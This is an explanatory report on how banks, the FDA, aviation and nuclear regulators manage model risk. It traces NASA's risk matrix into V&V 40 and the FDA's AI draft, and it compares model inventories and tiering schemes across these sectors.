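The FDA's version of model risk goes back to NASA. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, NASA became concerned about how it used simulations in critical decisions. It began to write a standard for them in May 2005 and issued the permanent version, NASA-STD-7009, in July 2008. *Verification, Validation and Uncertainty Quantification Theory Meets Aerospace Practice*, a set of slides by Zang, Barth and colleagues from the team that wrote the standard, describes the process. When senior managers reviewed the draft, NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory supported its requirements but asked which models they covered. In response, the team added a matrix called the "M&S Risk Assessment" (M&S means models and simulations).

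One side of the matrix rated the influence of a model's results on a decision, in five levels from negligible to controlling. The rating depended largely on what else the engineers knew, so results had minor influence if ample flight or test data existed for the real system, and controlling influence if none existed for essential aspects of it. The other side rated "decision consequence", in four levels up to catastrophic. A poor decision was catastrophic if it could kill somebody or push costs more than 50% over plan. Models in the red cells had to meet the standard, project managers decided whether those in the yellow cells did, and those in the green cells were exempt. On Ares I-X, a test flight of a new rocket in 2009, the chief engineer for systems integration took about a day to read the standard, rate the models and their credibility, and prepare a briefing.

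ASME's medical device committee then took up the same two factors, defining the risk of a model in its slides as a combination of "decision influence" and "consequence". Where the slides discuss using this risk to determine how much verification and validation a model needs, a footnote links to a document on NASA's standards website. The link contains the document number that Zang and colleagues give for NASA-STD-7009. The committee's definition of credibility also matches NASA's, "the quality to elicit belief or trust in M&S results", except that it has "predictions of the CM&S" in place of "M&S results" and adds "within a context of use". One of the committee's members was affiliated with NASA, and one of its vice-chairs, Tina Morrison, worked at the FDA.

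NASA had used the matrix to decide whether a model had to meet the standard at all, but the committee used it in V&V 40 to determine how much evidence a model needs. The committee's slides give the example of a scale for comparing a simulation with an experiment. At the bottom of the scale, an engineer looks at the two results side by side, and at the top, the engineer quantifies the uncertainty in both and includes it in the comparison. The higher the model risk, the higher the evidence should be on such scales. The consequences changed too, from lost crews and missed launches to harm to patients, though V&V 40 also counts what *Use of the FDA nozzle model to illustrate validation techniques* calls "undesirable non-patient related impacts".

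NASA has since renamed its own matrix, which the 2024 standard calls a "criticality" assessment, with five levels of consequence. "M&S risk" now means the potential for a model to fall short in representing the real system. This is close to the bank supervisors' inherent risk, and the FDA expressly excludes it from model risk. Device companies still use the old matrix, under the name that NASA now gives to this potential shortfall.

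The 2023 device guidance brought the V&V 40 approach into FDA submissions for physics-based models. In a January 2025 draft, the agency extended part of it to AI. A footnote credits V&V 40 for the question of interest, the context of use and the assessment of model risk, which make up the first three of the draft's seven steps. The FDA wrote the other four for AI, replacing V&V 40's questions about numerical solvers with questions about training data. The FDA also asks companies to consider how probable an adverse outcome is, whereas *Establishing the Credibility of Computational Models of Blood Pumps* (Goodin and Taskin, 2026) describes decision consequence under V&V 40 in terms of severity alone.

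The documented borrowings therefore run from spaceflight through mechanical engineering to medicine. *In silico trials*, a paper on using such models to evaluate medical products, notes that model risk "is not novel" to V&V 40, but none of these borrowings leads back to a bank supervisor. Banking and medicine seem to have arrived at the term "model risk" separately, which would explain why their definitions match so poorly.

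The FDA issued the 2025 document as a draft for public comment and marked it "Not for Implementation". A final version could differ in detail but would still be guidance. *Stage 3*, from CMAC, a British research centre for medicines manufacturing, also recommends the two-factor assessment, citing V&V 40 and M15, an international guideline on modelling in drug development.

### The seven steps

The FDA explains the first three steps with two invented cases. In the first, a drug sometimes causes a life-threatening reaction, so earlier trials kept every participant in hospital for 24 hours after a dose. The company now wants to use an AI model to identify low-risk participants who could go home. Step 1 is to define the question of interest, which is who can safely skip the hospital stay. Step 2 is to define the context of use. The model will predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics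 and laboratory values, and this prediction will be the only basis for deciding who stays. Step 3 is to assess model risk, which is high because the model has a high influence on the decision and the consequence of an error is also high, since a participant sent home might have the reaction without proper treatment.

In the second case, a factory uses an AI camera system to check that each vial of an injectable drug contains the right volume. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the factory also measures the volume in a sample of vials from each batch, which makes the model's influence low and its risk medium.

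That rating is open to question. The sample will probably reveal a fault that underfills a whole batch, but it will probably miss a fault that underfills one vial in 5,000, leaving the camera as the only check. Other evidence should lower a model's influence only if it would catch the same mistakes, and the FDA's example does not address whether the sample would.

In step 4, the company plans how to establish that the model is credible. It describes the model, its development data and how it was trained, and explains how it will test the model on independent data, such as data from a different clinical trial. If a person will work with the model, the company should evaluate the two together. The FDA may ask for very little of this for some low-risk models, and for all of it and more for high-risk models. The agency strongly encourages companies to discuss the risk rating and the plan with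 it early, which lets it comment before testing starts.

In step 5 the company carries out the plan. In step 6 it writes up the results, including any departures from the plan, and in step 7 it determines whether the model is adequate for its context of use. The draft lists five options for when the company or the FDA finds the model inadequate. The company can add other evidence to reduce the model's influence, test more rigorously or add development data, introduce controls on the risk, change the modelling approach, or give up or revise the context of use.

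A model judged adequate in step 7 may not stay adequate. A model used in a factory can lose accuracy when incoming data drift away from its training data, and some models change themselves. In these cases the FDA wants companies to monitor performance and to repeat some of the steps after a significant change.

### A worked example: the blood pump

Morrison and colleagues applied the V&V 40 method to a centrifugal blood pump in a 2019 paper. They used one simulation for two hypothetical products. In the first, the pump supports a patient during heart surgery, and in the second it gives short-term help to a failing heart. Goodin, who co-wrote that paper, retells the second case in detail with Taskin.

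The question of interest was whether the pump would destroy an acceptably small number of red blood cells in its intended use. Fast-moving blood experiences shear stress, a force that can tear cells open and release their haemoglobin, and engineers commonly estimate the damage with a power law:

damage = *A* × *τ*^*β* × *t*^*α*

Here damage is the fraction of haemoglobin released in one pass through the pump, *τ* is the shear stress and *t* is how long the blood is exposed to it. *A*, *β* and *α* are constants fitted to experiments, and published values vary. This formula can amplify errors in the simulated flow. If *β* were 2, for example, a 10% overestimate of the stress would lead to a 21% overestimate of the damage.

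The pump runs at 2,500 to 3,500 revolutions per minute and moves 2 to 6 litres of blood a minute. For the surgical use, the team used the simulation to find the two operating conditions likely to do the most damage, then tested real blood under those two and a third condition with low flow. For the heart-support use, they also relied on the simulation at two more extremes, for which they had no blood tests.

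This reliance made model influence high. Decision consequence was also high, since a patient whose pump damaged too much blood might need surgery or a new device. The pump simulation therefore scored 5 on the team's risk map, which runs from 1 (both factors low) to 5 (both high) and adds one point for each step up in either factor.

A score of 5 called for thorough evidence. The team estimated the numerical error in the flow and the blood damage. They measured velocities inside the pump by tracking particles in a blood-like fluid, and damage in pig or human blood, repeating each test five times at each condition. They used a Monte Carlo method, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly varied inputs, to see how uncertainty in the pump speed, flow rate and fluid properties affected the results. They expressed damage as a ratio to that of a pump already on the market, and a ratio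 above 1 was unacceptable.

| Condition | Blood tests | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Acceptable |
| 2 | Yes | Could exceed 1, given the uncertainty |
| 3 | Yes | Could exceed 1, given the uncertainty |
| 4 | No | Acceptable, if the errors resemble those at condition 1 |
| 5 | No | Simulation not credible enough to show that damage is acceptable |

The simulation was therefore not credible across the pump's whole operating range, so it failed for this context of use. The damage figures are hypothetical and are not evidence about a real pump, but they show where the assessment depends on judgement. The finding at condition 4 depends on borrowing the error from condition 1, and a reviewer who preferred the error from condition 2 or 3 might have rejected it. The risk score meant the team had to gather a great deal of evidence, but it did not determine which comparison to trust. *Use of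 the FDA nozzle model* acknowledges that deciding whether a model is sufficiently validated is "often subjective" even after rigorous work on the uncertainties.

Goodin and Taskin suggest filling the gap with animal tests, or by comparing measured damage from the new pump with measured damage from one already on the market. Either would also reduce the simulation's influence, and so its model risk, without making it more accurate.

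Their second case shows the effect of such later evidence. Another team simulated blood flow in the heart's left ventricle with an implanted pump, to find pump speeds that let the aortic valve open and kept enough blood moving. A wrong answer could contribute to a patient's death, so decision consequence was high. But animal and clinical trials were due to follow, so the team rated influence as low, which gave a score of 3. They compared the simulation with six bench experiments and found the weakest agreement at high pump speed. The model met or exceeded its targets for a medium-risk use, though Goodin and Taskin write that a model influencing safety decisions would need the highest scores.

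## Model inventory

A bank's model inventory lets an examiner check each of the bank's models and look for ones that depend on the same data or assumptions, since these could fail together.

An examiner can also start with a decision, such as the price of a car loan, and look for the model behind it in the inventory. If the model is not listed, nobody may be checking it. Because reading an inventory does not show which models are missing, the Federal Reserve and OCC recommended in 2011 that a bank's internal auditors assess whether the inventory was accurate and complete.

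### What a bank records

In SR 11-7, the OCC (2011) and the Federal Reserve listed what an entry should normally contain, allowing less detail for simpler models. The right-hand column below shows an invented entry for a model that predicts mortgage defaults.

| Field in SR 11-7 | Example |
|---|---|
| Purpose and products | Estimates the chance of default within a year on fixed-rate home loans |
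| Actual or expected usage | Pricing new loans |
| Restrictions on use | Not for loans to landlords |
| Type and source of inputs, and underlying components | Credit bureau scores; house-price forecast from another of the bank's models |
| Outputs and their intended use | A probability for each loan, used in the pricing formula |
| Whether it works properly, and last update | Working; refitted in March |
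| Exceptions to policy | Validation three months late, with approval |
| People responsible for development and validation | Two named employees |
| Completed and planned validation dates | Last June; next June |
| Period for which it should remain valid | Two years |

The agencies also wanted the inventory to include recently retired models. Any version of a model that needed its own validation should have a separate entry, cross-referenced to the other versions. Each line of business could keep its own list, but one party should maintain an inventory for the whole firm to help the bank evaluate its aggregate model risk.

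Suppose a bank has ten lending models, each with a 5% chance of going badly wrong in a given year. If their errors are independent, the chance that five or more go wrong in the same year is about 1 in 16,000. But if all ten rely on one house-price forecast and go wrong exactly when it does, the chance that all ten go wrong together is 1 in 20. A validator reviewing the models one at a time would find the same 5% risk in both cases. A firm-wide inventory would list the forecast as an input to all ten models.

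In SR 26-2, the Federal Reserve and the other agencies call keeping an inventory "common industry practice". They say only that an effective inventory has enough information for the bank to understand its model risks, individually and in aggregate, and no longer list the fields it should include. They have also dropped the earlier references to retired models, a firm-wide custodian and an audit of completeness.

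However, a bank could hardly follow the rest of SR 26-2 without an inventory. The agencies still recommend assessing aggregate risk, including reliance on "common assumptions, data, or methodologies". They also suggest that a bank identify models too unimportant to need much scrutiny and watch for conditions that would make them important, which requires at least a short list.

### Records that resemble an inventory

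Regulators and companies in other sectors keep many lists, some of which look like model inventories. The lists differ in what each entry represents.

| Record | Who keeps it | One entry | What you cannot learn from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank model inventory | The bank | A model, or a version needing its own validation | Whether other banks rely on the same model |
| FDA list of AI-enabled devices | The FDA | An authorised device | Which hospitals use it, and how |
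| Nuclear configuration records | The plant operator | A plant component or controlled document | Which models the operator uses outside the controlled documents |
| Approved nuclear analysis methods | The operator, in its licence documents | A method of calculation | Which models the operator uses for other purposes |
| Aviation design and parts records | Authorities, manufacturers and airlines | A certified design or an installed part | Which designs depended on the same calculation |
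| Federal AI use-case inventories | Each agency, with a combined list at the White House budget office | A use of AI | Often, which model is behind the use |

A possible medical counterpart to the bank inventory is the FDA's public *AI-Enabled Medical Devices List*. Each entry is an authorisation to sell a device, with a submission number and a decision date. By September 2026 the list had 1,614 entries, according to IntuitionLabs (2026), a software company. The list does not show how many hospitals, if any, use a device.

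The list also omits a good deal of medical AI. The FDA finds devices by searching public summaries of its decisions for AI-related terms, so it can miss a device whose summary does not use them. Lenz (2025), in *FDA’s Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*, pointed out that the agency did not update the list between September 2024 and July 2025. The FDA also regulates only a subset of AI in health care as medical devices, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Much of the software that hospitals use for billing or scheduling would therefore never appear on the list.

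Nuclear operators use configuration control to keep the plant, its drawings and its safety analysis consistent. When engineers replace a valve with a different type, they update the drawings and check that the analysis still holds. US operators also keep something close to a model inventory for the reactor core. A reactor's technical specifications, which are part of its licence, normally name the NRC-approved methods that the operator uses to calculate the core's operating limits. Operators must also report, at least once a year, any errors found in their emergency cooling models that affect the calculated fuel temperature. Neither requirement covers, for example, a model that schedules maintenance staff.

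Aviation authorities keep records of approved designs, and airlines track parts with a limited working life. An airline can therefore find every engine that contains a suspect turbine disc. But these records are organised by aircraft and part, so they offer no direct way to find every design that depended on the same flawed stress calculation.

### The federal use-case inventories

US federal agencies have published inventories of their own AI since an executive order of December 2020, and Congress later made this a legal requirement. These inventories list uses of AI, unlike the British government's registers, which list business-critical models. *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), from the White House's Office of Management and Budget, defines a use case as the specific scenario in which an agency designs, develops, buys or uses AI to advance its work. The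 Federal Reserve Board also lists use cases in its own *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), although it helped to write the guidance on model inventories for banks.

For each use, an agency reports details such as the problem the AI should solve, its outputs, its stage of development and the vendor's name. If the use is "high-impact" and fully deployed, the agency must also report whether it tested the system beforehand, obtained an independent review, and set up monitoring and an appeal process. These questions resemble a bank's questions about validation, but the agency answers them for each use of a model.

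OMB decided that it was impractical for agencies to report every use of common commercial software individually. It therefore lets them report 20 routine uses in bulk, including drafting documents and generating code, unless a use is high-impact. The US International Trade Commission's *2025 Inventory of AI Use Cases* (2026) lists only such uses. In one entry, the commission reports that it drafts documents with Microsoft's M365 Copilot and has between 1 and 100 licences or users.

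US federal agencies reported about 3,600 individual uses of AI for 2025. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the increase from 2024 at 69%, while Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) puts it at 105% because it starts from a lower count for 2024. Both figures partly reflect how agencies report their uses. NASA went from 18 uses to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase that Brookings found. In FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*, a NASA spokeswoman said that the agency had begun to include research and development, and that its actual use had not changed much.

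The entries often lack the most important information. Brookings found that entries for more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk information. Some agencies also omit the identification number that would let readers track a use from year to year even if its name changes.

Agencies can sometimes avoid these questions. A use is high-impact only if the AI's output is the "principal basis" for a decision or action with significant effects. In 110 cases, agencies determined that a use presumed to be high-impact was not. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the previous administration's AI policy, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is the principal basis when a person also takes part in the decision. Bracken (2026) reports in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* that the Small Business Administration's inspector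 general has called for better classification of the agency's high-impact uses.

### Hospitals

The FDA does not require hospitals to keep a list of the AI they use. The nearest thing to a national standard is *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*, guidance that the Joint Commission and the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI) issued together in September 2025. The Joint Commission is a non-profit that accredits most US hospitals, and CHAI's members include health systems and technology companies.

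The Joint Commission and CHAI want a hospital to oversee the AI tools it has built or bought, including AI embedded in other products. Their guidance also recommends an "AI dashboard" for monitoring and regular updates to the board on AI use and its outcomes. A hospital can do little of this without knowing which tools it has. The guidance therefore presupposes an inventory, but it never uses the word, and a hospital could set up a committee and a dashboard for its three best-known tools and overlook the rest.

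CHAI has since made the first step explicit. In slides on its May 2026 playbooks, it tells hospitals that are starting on an AI policy to "inventory current AI tools in use" (CHAI, 2026). The Joint Commission has also launched a voluntary certification of how hospitals govern AI, which does not cover the AI products themselves, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Releases AI Governance Playbooks; Joint Commission Launches Certification*. It had not made the guidance a condition of accreditation when *New guidance on responsible use of AI* (2026) appeared. That commentary suggests that courts may still consider the guidance when deciding whether a hospital is liable for harm, and that many hospitals may find it "aspirational".

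The Health Sector Coordinating Council, a coalition of health care companies and providers, gives more practical instructions in its *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026). The guide's model policy makes a hospital's IT applications department responsible for an inventory of all systems that include AI. The department should list features that someone could switch on later, and periodically search for AI that staff use without approval ("shadow AI").

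The council suggests that hospitals find AI they already have by monitoring the network for connections to known AI services and looking for programs that use unusual amounts of computing power. A hospital can also compare its list of medical devices with the FDA's list. This is a good use of the FDA's list, which doesn't show which devices each hospital has. The council gives example categories for sorting the tools but doesn't specify which fields each entry should have, so two hospitals could follow its advice and produce inventories that nobody could combine.

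Few hospitals seem to have made much progress on model inventories. In a survey by the market research firm Black Book Research, 29% had implemented and enforced AI policies covering "model inventory, lineage, and sign-offs", and another 48% were still drafting policies. The survey report, *U.S. Hospitals Underfund AI Governance as Adoption Accelerates*, also says that 37% tracked data inputs and model versions incompletely. The 29% figure combines three practices, so the share with an inventory could be higher.

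A lower figure comes from a 2025 survey by CHIME, an association of health care technology executives, and Censinet, which sells risk management software to hospitals. According to *Implementing AI in Academic Medicine*, an online book that cites the survey, 84% of US health systems had some form of AI steering committee, but only 10% had an automated inventory of the AI tools running in clinical settings. Some of the other 90% may keep a spreadsheet, which may be enough for a small hospital. But a committee without a list can review only the tools that someone brings to it.

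### A model inside a vendor's product

A model inventory is hardest to get right when an organisation buys a product that the vendor has built on another company's model. US agencies faced this problem in February 2026, when President Trump directed them to stop using products from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The agencies had six months to find and remove these products.

The use-case inventories were only partly helpful. About half of the 20 that FedScoop reviewed mentioned Claude or Anthropic, and its article *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting* calls this "almost certainly an undercount". The Treasury's inventory did not mention Claude, although roughly 100 of the department's engineers were writing code with Anthropic's products. Agencies may also have listed some uses under the name of a cloud provider or another reseller.

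The Department of Veterans Affairs did better, attributing a cybersecurity tool to the company Andesite AI and adding that the tool ran on Claude through an Amazon cloud service. Whoever filled in the entry had to add the model's name on their own initiative, because OMB's form has fields for the names of the vendor and the system but not the model.

The Department of Health and Human Services told its divisions to identify where they depended on Claude, and *U.S. Government Bans Use of Anthropic Products*, by the law firm Taft, advised government contractors to do the same. A court paused the directive banning the products on 26 March, and the GSA (2026), the government's main purchasing agency, restored access to Anthropic's models. The ban arose from a political dispute, but agencies would have needed the same search if someone had found a dangerous fault in Claude.

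A bank that followed SR 11-7 would have been better prepared, at least in theory. The guidance, which the FDIC (2024) also published, applied the same principles to vendors' models as to a bank's own. Banks were to require vendors to explain a product's components, and the inventory had a place for underlying components, including other models. A vendor could name the model it had built on without disclosing its code.

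SR 26-2 leaves more room for a gap in the inventory. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies still want banks to understand vendors' models, but they exclude generative AI from the guidance. A vendor's fraud detection product could therefore belong in the inventory while the language model that writes the product's explanations does not. The agencies let each bank choose controls for tools outside the guidance.

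A hospital can use network monitoring to detect a program that contacts an AI service directly. But if the program sends a patient's conversation to the vendor, whose servers then pass it to the language model, the hospital sees only a connection to the vendor. It then has to ask the vendor which models it uses, preferably before signing the contract. The Health Sector Coordinating Council lets each hospital decide, based on its risk tolerance, whether to require vendors to disclose this.

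The FDA's list would not answer the question either. AuntMinnie reported in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update* that in July 2025 the agency said it would explore ways to tag devices containing foundation models, which are large models that developers adapt to many tasks. The agency encouraged manufacturers to state in their public summaries whether a device contains one.

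### Does a product regulator need an inventory?

Bank examiners need a model inventory because a bank can start using a model without telling anyone outside the bank. The FDA, by contrast, already has a file on each higher-risk device, including the model inside it, because manufacturers must submit these devices to the agency before selling them. If a device turns out to be faulty, the manufacturer can trace the units it sold and recall them. On this view, a separate inventory of models would repeat what is already in the files and would soon be out of date.

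This argument is strong when faults are confined to one product, but weaker when products share a component. Suppose 40 manufacturers train their scan-reading software on the same public image collection, and many of the images turn out to have the wrong diagnosis. Each device may have passed its own review, but the FDA would need to know which 40 to re-examine. Files organised by device would be slow to search if manufacturers had described their data differently.

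In 2009, the NRC warned operators about a fault of this kind. Older computer codes for nuclear fuel did not properly account for the way uranium fuel conducts heat less well the longer it stays in a reactor, so they could underestimate the fuel's temperature. The same weakness could affect every plant whose safety analysis relied on such a code. Licence documents identify the main methods each plant uses, so the NRC could work out which plants to check without an inventory of every model in the industry.

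A product regulator may therefore need only part of an inventory, namely a searchable record of the components that products share. The FDA already requires something similar for cybersecurity. Since 2023, manufacturers of devices that can connect to the internet have had to submit a "software bill of materials" listing the devices' commercial and open-source software, which helps the agency find devices that contain vulnerable code. Manufacturers could add the base model and the main training data to the list, though they might regard the data as a trade secret.

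Even then, the FDA would have to examine each device separately, because a mislabelled set of images might ruin software that detects bleeding in the brain but make no difference to software that only sorts scans by body part. The agency also couldn't see how hospitals use the devices, or whether one hospital depends on the same base model for reading scans, drafting notes and ordering drugs. Only the hospital can keep a list of these uses, and the FDA has little authority to make it do so.

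## Tiering

A large bank can have more than a thousand models and too few validators to examine them all closely. It therefore sorts them into tiers and puts most of its effort into the top one. Medical device, aviation and nuclear regulators also scale scrutiny to risk, but they rank different things, and a high rank triggers different work in each sector.

The legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin list the decisions behind any tiering scheme (recounted in Fry, 2025, *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*). A regulator has to decide whom the risk threatens, how much of it is tolerable, how to assess it, how to sort it into categories, and what each category means for the regulator's work.

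### What a tier can rank

Severity is the harm that one failure would cause. Reliance is how far people act on an output with nothing else to catch a mistake. The FDA's draft on AI in drug development calls severity "decision consequence" and reliance "model influence". Even an unreliable model poses no risk if nobody uses its outputs, as Di Francesco, Forest and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Your Model Risk ALARP?* Exposure is how much depends on the model in total, such as the value of a loan portfolio or the number of machines the model monitors.

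Together with the error rate, these quantities give a rough estimate of the harm to expect in a year:

expected harm = number of outputs × error rate × share of errors that people act on × harm per error

Suppose two models each make one mistake per 1,000 outputs. One screens card payments 100,000 times a year. Staff catch half of its mistakes, and the rest cost $200 each. The other sets the safe load for a crane ten times a year, nobody checks it, and a mistake costs $1 million. Each model's mistakes have an expected cost of $10,000 a year. A tiering scheme that ranks models by exposure would put the payment model first, while one that ranks them by severity or reliance would put the crane model first.

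A model usually gets its tier before anyone knows its error rate, because the tier determines how hard people will look for errors. Bank supervisors partly make up for this by treating a model's complexity as a sign that errors are likely.

### Banks assign their own tiers

Under SR 26-2, a model's exposure and purpose together determine its "materiality". The Federal Reserve and the other agencies recommend more rigorous testing, validation and oversight for more material models. Monitoring may be enough for a model that the bank considers immaterial. The agencies do not specify a number of tiers or any cutoffs. They note that similar models can present different risks at different banks, so banks may reasonably rank them differently.

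Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, gives more detail in *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), known as SS1/23. It applies to firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models, and took effect in May 2024. Each model should get two ratings:

- Materiality covers size, such as the value of a portfolio or the number of customers, and how important the model is to business decisions, including its potential effect on the firm's solvency.
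- Complexity covers the quality of the data, the choice of method, the way the firm has implemented the model and how heavily it uses the model. For newer techniques it may also cover bias and how hard the model is to interpret.

The resulting tier governs how rigorously and how often the firm validates the model, and how closely it monitors the model in between. The PRA does not prescribe how to combine the ratings, so one bank might put a simple model that covers a huge portfolio in its top tier while another puts it in a middle tier. Seven of the 26 respondents to the consultation still found the tiering principle too prescriptive. They thought weighing so many factors could produce a method nobody understood. The PRA kept the complexity rating but let firms choose which factors to include.

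### The FDA assigns a class

The FDA has sorted about 1,700 generic types of device into three classes, under a law that Congress passed in 1976.

- Class I devices, such as elastic bandages, need only general controls, including registration, proper labelling and reports of serious injuries.
- Class II devices, such as powered wheelchairs, also need special controls, for example a performance standard or particular tests. The manufacturer usually has to show substantial equivalence to a marketed device.
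- Class III devices, such as pacemakers, sustain life, are important to preventing serious harm to health, or could pose an unreasonable risk, and the controls for the lower classes are not enough to assure safety and effectiveness. They normally need full approval, usually with clinical evidence.

A medical device's class reflects how severe the potential harm is and how well existing controls can contain it. A device that could kill someone may still be in Class II if engineers know how to test it. The number of units sold does not affect its class.

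A manufacturer looks up its device type in the regulations and cannot choose a lower class, however confident its engineers are. It can influence the class somewhat through the intended use it declares. A new type of device with no equivalent on the market starts in Class III and stays there unless the manufacturer persuades the FDA that a lower class would be safe.

### Aviation ranks the worst effect

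Aircraft manufacturers set a software level based on what would happen to the aircraft if the software malfunctioned. Each level of the DO-178C standard corresponds to a category of failure, listed in *DesCert* (2022), and requires the developer to meet a set number of objectives. The numbers below come from Umer's *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025).

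| Level | Worst effect of a software failure | Objectives |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: normally the loss of the aircraft | 71 |
| B | Hazardous: a large loss of safety margin, or serious or fatal injury to a few people | 69 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin or much more work for the crew | 62 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | 26 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 |

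The largest step is from Level D to Level C. At Level D, the developer mainly has to show that the finished program does what its high-level requirements specify. Level C adds checks of the program's internal design and source code. Level A has only two more objectives than Level B, but one of them can be expensive. It requires testers to show that when a decision in the software depends on several conditions, each condition can change the outcome by itself. The counts also don't show that someone other than the developer must verify more of the objectives at higher levels.

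The level says nothing about how likely the software is to fail, and it is the same for one aircraft as for a fleet of 500. Holloway and Graydon (2018), who reconstructed the reasoning behind DO-178C in *Explicate ’78*, describe the levels as based on the worst possible effect that anomalous behaviour could have on an aircraft. Reliance matters only where something else on board, such as a second computer of a different design, would stop an error from reaching that effect. (Europe's aviation authority has separate levels for AI, which do rank how much a person hands over to the system.)

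The manufacturer proposes the level, and the authority, or engineers acting on its behalf, reviews it. According to *Design Dimensions for Software Certification* (2019), passenger entertainment systems are typical of Level E.

### Nuclear plants cross two scales

Nuclear regulators traditionally sort components into two classes. A component is "safety-related" if it is needed in specified accidents to keep the coolant in, shut down the reactor or limit the release of radiation. All other components are classed as not safety-related, however useful they are.

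Probabilistic risk assessment, which estimates how often combinations of failures would damage the reactor core, made this line look crude. Some safety-related valves hardly affected the risk, while some ordinary pumps affected it a lot. One operator, the South Texas Project, won approval in November 1997 to apply less quality assurance to many safety-related parts that it had judged unimportant. It saved less than it had hoped because the parts still had to meet separate rules on earthquakes, harsh environments and engineering codes, as the NRC later acknowledged, and replacing them remained expensive.

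The NRC responded with a rule that covers most of these requirements at once, 10 CFR 50.69, explained in *Risk-Informed Categorization and Treatment of Structures, Systems and Components* (2004). Operators may choose whether to use it. It keeps the old line and adds a second one for safety significance, which gives four "risk-informed safety classes" (RISC):

| | Safety-related | Not safety-related |
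|---|---|---|
| **Safety-significant** | RISC-1 | RISC-2 |
| **Low safety significance** | RISC-3 | RISC-4 |

Operators save money on RISC-3 parts. The eCFR's *Risk-informed categorization and treatment of structures, systems and components* exempts these parts from the NRC's full quality assurance programme and from several rules on testing, qualification and reporting. Operators must still have "reasonable confidence" that the parts would work in an accident, test them periodically and correct faults. For RISC-2, the rule instead adds a duty to check that maintenance of these ordinary parts supports the reliability the operator assumed when it sorted them.

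Industry guidance that the NRC accepts uses two measures of how significant a part of a nuclear plant is to safety. "Risk achievement worth" is the factor by which the estimated frequency of core damage would rise if the part never worked. If core damage would normally occur once in 100,000 years, but once in 20,000 years without a certain valve, the valve scores 5. Any score above 2 counts as significant. The "Fussell-Vesely" measure is the share of the core damage frequency that involves the part failing, and a share above 0.5% counts as significant. A valve that seldom fails can score low on the second measure and still be significant on the first because the plant relies on it heavily.

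A panel of the operator's own experts assigns the categories. The panel must have expertise in risk assessment, safety analysis, plant operation, design engineering and system engineering. The NRC approves the process in advance but not each assignment. Its inspectors, following NRC guidance from 2021, later check whether the operator has corrected the categories in light of experience. A nuclear operator therefore has less freedom than a bank but more than a device manufacturer.

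### One model in four places

Suppose a company sells a model that uses temperature and vibration readings to predict whether a part will fail within a month. Technicians use the prediction to schedule repairs and continue their usual inspections. Four customers each use it for something different: a bank's data centre, an infusion pump, an aircraft engine and a reactor coolant pump.

| Use | What gets the rank | Likely rank | Consequence |
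|---|---|---|---|
| Data centre | The model | Immaterial | The bank lists it and monitors its performance |
| Infusion pump | The pump with its software | Class II | The FDA normally compares it with a pump already on the market |
| Aircraft engine | The software on board | Level D | The developer meets 26 objectives |
| Reactor coolant pump | The monitoring system | RISC-4 | Ordinary industrial practice is enough |

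The data centre model uses statistics to produce an estimate, so it is a model under SR 26-2. But it does not support a portfolio, measure financial risk or help the bank meet a regulatory requirement. The bank would probably consider it immaterial, even if a cooling failure could stop millions of customers from making payments, because SR 26-2 counts only the financial consequences. Under SS1/23, the same model might rank higher if it were a neural network, because of its complexity.

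An infusion pump delivers drugs at a controlled rate, and a wrong rate can kill. From 2005 to 2009, the FDA received about 56,000 reports of adverse events involving these pumps, and manufacturers issued 87 recalls. The agency kept the pumps in Class II but asked for more evidence, including a structured argument that each new pump was safe. If a hospital ran a prediction model on a maintenance server instead of inside the pump, the model might not be a medical device.

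The aircraft model gets Level D only if a missed warning would have at most a minor effect on the flight. *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) finds that a machine-learning system can meet the Level D objectives despite major incompatibilities with conventional software development. If the model could also shut down an engine, the level might rise to A. An airliner can fly on one of its two engines, but both would run the same software, so one error could stop both. If the airline analysed the readings on the ground instead, DO-178C would not apply.

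The reactor coolant pump pushes water through the core. Its casing is safety-related because it holds in the coolant, but its motor generally is not. A monitoring model that the plant's risk assessment does not rely on would probably be in RISC-4, the lowest category. Electrical equipment can still be hard to categorize, because a single piece may serve several mechanical systems in different categories, as the engineering society IEEE PES notes. If the operator used the model to justify fewer inspections of safety-significant pump seals, it would also have to check that the seals remained as reliable as it had assumed. The model could then face scrutiny because of its role in seal inspections, even while it stayed in RISC-4.

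A change in use also affects the tier differently in each scheme. If each customer went from monitoring ten machines to 10,000, the bank might move the model up a tier, but the FDA class and the software level would stay the same. If each customer stopped its inspections and relied on the model alone, the nuclear operator would have to revisit its assumptions about reliability. The software level would rise only if a missed warning could now have a worse effect in flight. The pump would stay in Class II, though its manufacturer might need a new clearance. The bank ought to raise the model's rating, but people outside the bank might not check whether it had for a long time.

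### Under-classification

Whoever assigns a model's tier often pays for the scrutiny that comes with it, and so has an incentive to choose a low one. The PRA tries to counter this by making the model's owner accountable for the tier and having validators reassess it independently. But lower tiers are validated less often, so the error may go unnoticed longest when a model is wrongly placed in the lowest tier. The PRA also asks firms to review the tiering method itself periodically, which could reveal the error sooner.

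There seem to be no published figures on how often banks get tiers wrong. The consultancy Jaywing reports in *The PRA’s AI roundtable* that in October 2025 the regulator found banks applying several parts of SS1/23 inconsistently. Jaywing lists inaccurate tiering among the problems and warns that it distorts a bank's view of its total risk. Jaywing sells risk services to banks, so it has a commercial interest in the problem, but the warning is plausible.

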